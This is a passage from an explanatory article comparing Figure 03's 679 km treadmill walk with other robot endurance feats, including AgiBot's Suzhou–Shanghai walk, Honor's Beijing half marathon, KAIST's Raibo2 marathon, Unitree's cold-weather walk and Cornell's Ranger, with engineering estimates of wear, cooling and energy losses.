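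The furnace also destroyed evidence about wear. The knees, hips and ankles of a Figure 02 from Spartanburg would have been through hundreds of thousands of factory steps. Engineers could have measured the play in their gears to check whether a treadmill wears a leg in the same way as factory work. Figure did not say in its statement whether it took such measurements in the months after the robots returned, or whether a BMW robot is among the few it kept in storage.

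### Figure 03 in Hall 52

BMW announced its next project with Figure in June 2026. Figure 03 works in Hall 52, one of the plant's assembly and logistics halls, on a job called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in the slots of a trolley. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly line, where workers receive the parts in the order they need them.

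This is less predictable than loading a welding fixture, because the parts may have shifted, turned or partly covered one another. The robot also has to pull a heavy metal cart. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that fixed automation or a six-axis arm could not do the whole job. That may be true of an arm bolted to the floor, but it does not show that the robot needs legs. BMW is testing AEON, a humanoid with wheels instead of feet, at its Leipzig plant (The Robot Report, *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version*, 2026).

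Figure calls the work at Spartanburg a "first demonstration". A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that BMW was still validating the application and was not announcing a target number of robots (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*). Two robots can take turns at the plant, as they can at the sorting belt. Neither company has published operating hours or failures for the new project.

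Pulling the cart puts a load on the legs that neither the treadmill nor the sorting belt did. If a loaded cart weighs 200 kg and its rolling resistance is 2% of that weight, the robot has to pull with about 40 newtons. With the handle a metre above the floor, it must shift its centre of mass about 7 cm away from the cart to avoid tipping over. If a wheel catches on a crack and the force doubles, the robot has a fraction of a second to lean further or take a step.

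## Long walks and races by other robots

Several other robots have made long walks or runs since 2011, all shorter than 679 km. They carried their own batteries, and most also had to deal with hills, weather or traffic.

### AgiBot's walk from Suzhou to Shanghai

The A2, a humanoid made by the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, left Jinji Lake in Suzhou on the evening of 10 November 2025 and reached the Bund, Shanghai's historic waterfront, in the early hours of 13 November, after walking 106.286 km. Guinness World Records' *Humanoid robot stuns passersby as it walks over 100 km across China* (2026) gives the time as 56 hours, 7 minutes and 49 seconds, and reports that nobody guided the robot or controlled it remotely.

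The A2 is 169 cm tall, about the same height as Figure 03. It walked along highways and city streets and over varied surfaces, and obeyed the traffic rules, according to AgiBot's statement in The Standard's *Chinese humanoid robots three day walk sets world record*. On such a route, a robot has to find its way, notice kerbs and leave room for scooters. Many roads also slope by about 2% towards the gutter to drain rainwater, so a robot walking along the edge has uneven loads on its legs and has to correct a slight sideways lean for hours.

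AgiBot's team changed the battery 15 times. Switching off a standing humanoid to change its battery is awkward because its knees fold once the motors lose current. In a hot swap, a second power source, such as another battery pack, keeps the motors and computers running while someone replaces the empty pack. The computers then don't have to restart and locate the robot again. According to Xinhua's *Chinese humanoid robot sets Guinness World Record with 106-km inter-city walk* (2025), a hot-swap system kept the A2 active for the whole journey.

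With 15 changes, the robot used up to 16 full batteries, or one for every 6.6 km. Figure 03 would need fewer stops, but they would be longer because it recharges through its feet. At its average pace over the first nine treadmill days, it would have to recharge about eight times to cover the same distance, and the recharging would take at least nine hours in total.

The A2 did not walk continuously, although heise online's *Guinness World Record* calls the walk non-stop. Guinness reports that the team took a 17-hour rest and that the robot stopped for seven minutes during a downpour. The 56 hours must include the rest, or the robot would have arrived on the evening of 13 November instead of early that morning. If it stood still while the team rested, it walked for about 39 hours at an average of 2.7 km/h, slightly faster than Figure 03's average over the first nine days. Xinhua's phrase "without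 shutting down" may be accurate, since the robot could have stood with its power on during the rest.

An earlier AgiBot test was closer to Figure's. On 17 August 2025 the A2 completed a 24-hour autonomous walk in temperatures of nearly 40 °C, which make it harder for motors to cool. The company broadcast the walk live, so viewers could watch for falls and stops that might not be visible in a time-lapse.

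The A2's walk to Shanghai put far less wear on its legs than the treadmill walk put on Figure 03's. If the A2's steps were also 0.45 m long, each of its legs took about 118,000 steps, less than a sixth of the 750,000 for each of Figure 03's. But the A2 had to navigate, handle uneven ground and keep working through battery changes, none of which Figure's test required.

### Why 679 km does not break AgiBot's record

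AgiBot holds the Guinness World Record for the longest journey walked by a humanoid robot. The public entry, *Longest journey walked by a humanoid robot*, lists the holder, distance, place and dates. The only rule it includes is that applicants must be at least 16 years old. A Guinness adjudicator presented the certificate on 20 November, according to Pandaily's *AgiBot Expedition A2 Completes World's First 100 km Inter-City Trek* (2025).

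The walk that Guinness accepted suggests some of the other conditions. A team could follow the robot, change its batteries and stop for most of a day. Guinness emphasizes that nobody steered the robot, but does not say whether steering would have disqualified it.

Figure 03 stayed in one room on a treadmill, so its walk was not a journey from one place to another. The two walks also differed in nearly every condition that affects how hard it is to cover a kilometre.

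| | Figure 03 on the treadmill | AgiBot A2 on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 679 km | 106.286 km |
| Elapsed time | 13 days | 56 hours |
| Surface | Moving belt | Highways and city streets |
| Power | Cable | Batteries, changed 15 times |
| Reported rests | Not disclosed | 17 hours for the team, 7 minutes for rain |
| Evidence for the distance | Adcock's posts | Guinness certificate |

Even the distances were measured differently. A treadmill typically calculates distance from the turns of a roller, so a 1% error in the roller setting would put the 679 km figure off by nearly 7 km. Anyone who knows the A2's route can check its length on a map.

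Guinness keeps separate treadmill records for human runners and could do the same for robots. AgiBot's 106 km walk would not count in a treadmill category. Guinness would have to decide whether a robot may use a cable, how long it may stop and whether technicians may replace parts. Figure would then need a log of stops and repairs, which Adcock has not published.

### Honor's half marathon in Beijing

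On 19 April 2026, a humanoid built by the Chinese smartphone maker Honor won a half marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human world record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The previous year's winning time was 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner was a robot called Tiangong Ultra and that only six of the 20 teams finished that year.

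Honor's robot is called Lightning, or Flash in Xinhua's translation. It averaged 25 km/h over the 21.0975 km, more than three times the 2025 winner's speed and nearly six times Figure 03's listed speed.

More than 100 teams entered in 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that one robot started every 30 seconds, and a judge in a golf cart followed each one, recording battery changes, rule violations and penalties. The organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which decided the race. A remotely controlled Lightning finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but its adjusted time of 57 minutes and 59 seconds put it behind three Lightnings that steered themselves.

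About 40% of the robots ran autonomously. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that their teams had mapped the course beforehand and support crews followed them, so they did not have to explore. Human runners used separate lanes. People could intervene with an autonomous robot in only four kinds of situation (Li, 2026). Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that the robots had a specialized form of autonomy, like a car following its lane.

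A finishing time may cover more than one robot or battery. In 2025, a team could replace its robot during the race in return for a time penalty, according to CGTN (2025). Xinhua's photographs from 2026 show engineers changing batteries on several robots, but its report does not say whether the winner needed a change.

#### Cooling and long legs

Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that cooling is the bottleneck in long runs. A motor can absorb the heat of a short sprint, but over 50 minutes it has to shed heat about as fast as it produces it.

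Honor adapted a liquid-cooling system from its smartphones. In such a system, a pump moves liquid past the hot parts and then to a surface where air cools it. Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) gives the flow as more than four litres a minute. If the liquid is mostly water, that flow removes about 280 watts for every degree the liquid warms. With a rise of five degrees, it would remove 1.4 kW, three times Figure 03's average power draw.

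The second design choice was leg length. Lightning is 169 cm tall, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record*, and its effective leg length is 95 cm. A person of that height has hip joints about 90 cm above the ground. EqualOcean reports that Honor achieved the 95 cm length by shifting the joints' centres of rotation.

A longer leg moves the body further for the same swing. If a 95 cm leg swings from 30 degrees in front of vertical to 30 degrees behind it while the foot is on the ground, the body moves 2 × 0.95 × sin 30°, or 0.95 m. A 90 cm leg would move it 0.90 m.

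But Lightning cannot reach its speed by walking. When a robot walks over a straight leg, its hip follows an arc around the foot, and gravity has to be strong enough to hold the body on that arc. This sets a limit:

*v*² ≤ *gL*

Here *v* is speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is leg length. For a 95 cm leg, the limit is about 3.1 metres a second. Lightning averaged 7 metres a second, so it had to run, with both feet off the ground during part of each step.

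A robot's feet hit the ground harder when it runs than when it walks. Ding pointed out that the fastest robots had big hip and knee motors but very light shins and feet. The foot loses most of its kinetic energy when it hits the ground, so a lighter foot wastes less energy at each step.

If Lightning took 200 steps a minute, as a fast human runner might, it took about 10,000 in the race, and each leg landed 5,000 times, about 1/150 as often as in the treadmill test. But if a running landing puts twice as much stress on a metal bracket as a walking one, and the fatigue exponent is 10, each running landing does about 1,000 times as much damage. The race would then fatigue the bracket as much as five million walking strides. A bearing's life falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load would do only eight times as much damage per revolution. The race may therefore be a harsher test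 of a leg's metal structure than 13 days of slow walking, but it is a weak test of bearings and of motor insulation, which ages over thousands of hours.

#### Falls and collisions

Associated Press reports that one robot fell flat at the start line and another hit a barrier. According to Ara (2026), the remotely controlled Lightning fell 100 metres before the finish but still recorded the fastest time. Scientific American describes a Lightning, probably the same one, that crashed into a barricade, fell and stayed down until its handlers set it upright. Xinhua's photographs show another entrant falling and one riding on a support vehicle.

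In a race, a robot that falls can lose a few seconds and still do well. On a treadmill, the belt would carry a fallen robot backwards until a strap held it or someone stopped the motor. If Figure's robot ever fell, the test almost certainly needed an intervention.

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, dismissed the race as a publicity stunt, arguing that running a mapped course away from people shows nothing about working safely among them. This is a fair criticism of the race as evidence of usefulness, and it applies equally to a treadmill. Fern gave the machines more credit because many of the 2025 robots broke while this year's held together, an improvement he attributed to engineering and investment.

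Ding went further and said that hardware was no longer the limit. A 50-minute race is too short to support this, because customers need a robot's joints to last for thousands of hours. Figure 02's forearms kept failing at BMW in a job that involved no running.

### Raibo2's marathon on one charge

Raibo2 is a four-legged robot from KAIST, a university in Daejeon, South Korea. On 17 November 2024 it completed the Sangju Gotgam Marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on a single battery charge. The course had two 50-metre hills, at 14 km and 28 km, according to The Korea Times (2024). Fallen leaves made parts of the road slippery.

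People steered Raibo2. KAIST RAILAB, which built the robot, says the team included a controller, a camera operator and someone to deal with the crowd, and each member covered 10 km stretches. The robot had previously walked 43 km on one charge. The Asia Business Daily's 2024 headline, *This Time, a Quadruped Robot Takes on the Marathon Full Course Again*, implies that it had also attempted a marathon before. The Sangju result therefore doesn't show how often Raibo2 would succeed.

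Raibo2 used 1,280 Wh, less than two-thirds of its 2,016 Wh battery. *RAIBO2* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the robot could have covered about 67 km on a full battery. Raibo2's cost of transport was 0.25, compared with an estimated 1.1 for Figure 03 over its first nine days on the treadmill.

#### Finding the losses

Hwangbo and colleagues also used a treadmill, to measure the robot's power losses. On a level belt at constant speed, the power drawn from the battery equals the total losses. The team multiplied the battery's voltage by its current to get this total, then measured or calculated each loss separately. The table gives the results at 3 metres a second for a version of the robot with a smaller battery.

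| Where the energy went | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance of the motor windings | 120.6 W | 40.2% |
| Electronics that drive the motors | 81.3 W | 27.1% |
| Friction in the joints | 40.0 W | 13.4% |
| Computer, sensors and power distribution | 28.7 W | 9.6% |
| Feet hitting the ground | 19.3 W | 6.4% |
| Slipping and other mechanical losses | 8.8 W | 2.9% |
| Magnetic losses in the motors' iron | 1.0 W | 0.3% |

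For the windings, the team recorded the current while the robot ran and multiplied its square by the effective resistance of 0.104 ohms from the manufacturer's data.

To isolate the drive electronics, the engineers removed the rotor, the part of a motor that turns, and sent a steady current through the windings. With nothing moving, the power could go only into the windings and the electronics. They subtracted the known winding loss and fitted a curve to the rest:

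*P* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*I* + *a*₂*I*²

*P* is the power lost in the electronics and *I* is the current. The first term is the power the circuits use even without a load. The second comes from the transistors, which lose a little energy each time they switch on or off. The third comes from electrical resistance.

The team calculated each foot's kinetic energy just before it landed and assumed the foot lost all of it on impact. They estimated joint friction by comparing an actuator's input and output torque. They counted the remaining mechanical loss as slipping, so that figure is the least certain in the table.

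#### Cutting the losses

Some remedies conflict. A higher gear ratio lets the motor hold up the leg with less current. Doubling the ratio halves the torque the motor needs and cuts the heat in its windings to about a quarter. But the rotor then resists changes in the leg's motion four times as strongly, so the foot hits the ground as if it were heavier. Hwangbo and colleagues chose a fairly low ratio of 7.15 to 1 and reduced the current instead with efficient motors and legs that weigh 1.1 kg each without their actuators.

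They also taught the robot to run with straighter legs, which need less torque at the knee. It could run stably at 3 metres a second with its legs at up to 86% of their full length.

In the drive electronics, they doubled the usual thickness of copper on the circuit boards to lower the resistance. A better layout let them lower the value of a resistor, which slows the transistors' switching, from 180 ohms to 10, so each transistor spends less time half on, when it wastes the most energy. They also reduced the switching rate from 20,000 to 15,000 times a second.

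The walking controller, like Figure's, was trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward penalised high motor currents and feet that were still moving fast just before landing. The penalty on motor current took account of magnetic saturation, where a motor's iron can hold little more magnetism and extra current adds less and less torque. A controller trained without this detail used high torques more often.

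On downhill stretches, Raibo2's motors worked as generators and returned energy to the robot. In tests on 7-degree slopes, this roughly offset the extra mechanical power it needed to climb.

The marathon shows how much careful accounting of energy use can extend a robot's range on a battery. Figure 03 did not have to conserve battery power because it was powered through a cable. But Raibo2 does not have to balance on one foot. When it trots, it stands on two diagonally opposite feet at a time, and the other two land soon enough to catch many stumbles. The race also lasted only about one-seventieth as long as the treadmill test. Hwangbo and colleagues expect their methods to help two-legged robots too, though a humanoid would also have to power its arms and hands.

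### Unitree's walk at −47.4 °C

In February 2026 the Chinese company Unitree announced that its G1 humanoid had taken more than 130,000 steps in the snow in Altay, in north-western China, at temperatures as low as −47.4 °C. The robot traced the emblem of the Winter Olympics, and a broadcaster used the footage in a promotional video, according to eHangzhou's *CMG features robot in promo for 2026 Milano Cortina Winter Olympics* (2026). Unitree claims that no humanoid had walked autonomously in such cold before, according to eWeek's *China's Unitree G1 Becomes First Humanoid Robot to Walk 130,000 Steps* (2026).

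The robot wore a padded jacket and plastic sleeves on its legs. Satellite navigation gave its position to within centimetres (Ngo, 2026, *China's humanoid robot becomes first in the world to take 130,000 steps*). The robot needed this precision to draw the emblem. Indoors, a robot usually cannot receive satellite signals well enough to navigate this way.

Extreme cold causes almost the opposite problems to a long warm run. Grease thickens, so the motors need more torque to turn the joints. Cable insulation stiffens and may crack when it bends. Lithium-ion batteries also deliver less energy because their ions move more slowly.

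The G1's battery lasts two hours at most in ordinary conditions, according to heise online's *Record-breaking*. At Figure 03's early treadmill pace of 93 steps a minute, the G1's 130,000 steps would take about 23 hours, so the team would have had to change or recharge the battery at least 11 times, perhaps over several days of filming. The step total is therefore weak evidence of endurance, and each leg took the load only about 65,000 times. However, Figure's laboratory treadmill walk did not test the effects of stiff cables or thick grease.

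### The Cornell Ranger in 2011

Fifteen years earlier, on 1 and 2 May 2011, a much simpler robot, Cornell University's Ranger, walked 65.24 km on one battery charge, going more than 30 hours without stopping. *Design and control of Ranger* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) describes it as a "four-legged biped". Its outer two legs swing together as one leg and its inner two as the other, so it cannot easily tip over sideways. It has no knees, arms or hands, and a person steered it with a radio control made for model planes.

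Ranger walked 307.75 laps of a 212-metre indoor track. *Supplementary Information for the paper Low-bandwidth reflex-based control for lower power walking* (Bhounsule, Cortell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the robot took 186,076 steps in 30 hours, 49 minutes and 2 seconds, that it used 16 watts on average, and that nobody touched it during the walk.

The low power came partly from the mechanical design. Ranger weighed 9.9 kg. Its curved feet let it stand on one leg without using the ankle motors, and a spring at the hip helped swing the legs. Ranger's cost of transport was 0.28, which the team later reduced to 0.19 with a better controller.

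Ranger's was the run most like Figure 03's, since a robot on a flat indoor track also repeats nearly the same stride for hours. Each pair of Ranger's legs took the load about 93,000 times, an eighth of the total for each of Figure 03's legs. Ranger had to make its battery last and follow the curves of the track, but it avoided most of the difficulty of balancing a humanoid body.

The Cornell engineers also reported that a steel cable that worked an ankle on an earlier version of Ranger snapped because acidic residue from soldering had corroded it. They later glued the cables into carbon-fibre tubes instead, and tapered the thickness of the tubes at the connections to reduce the concentration of stress.
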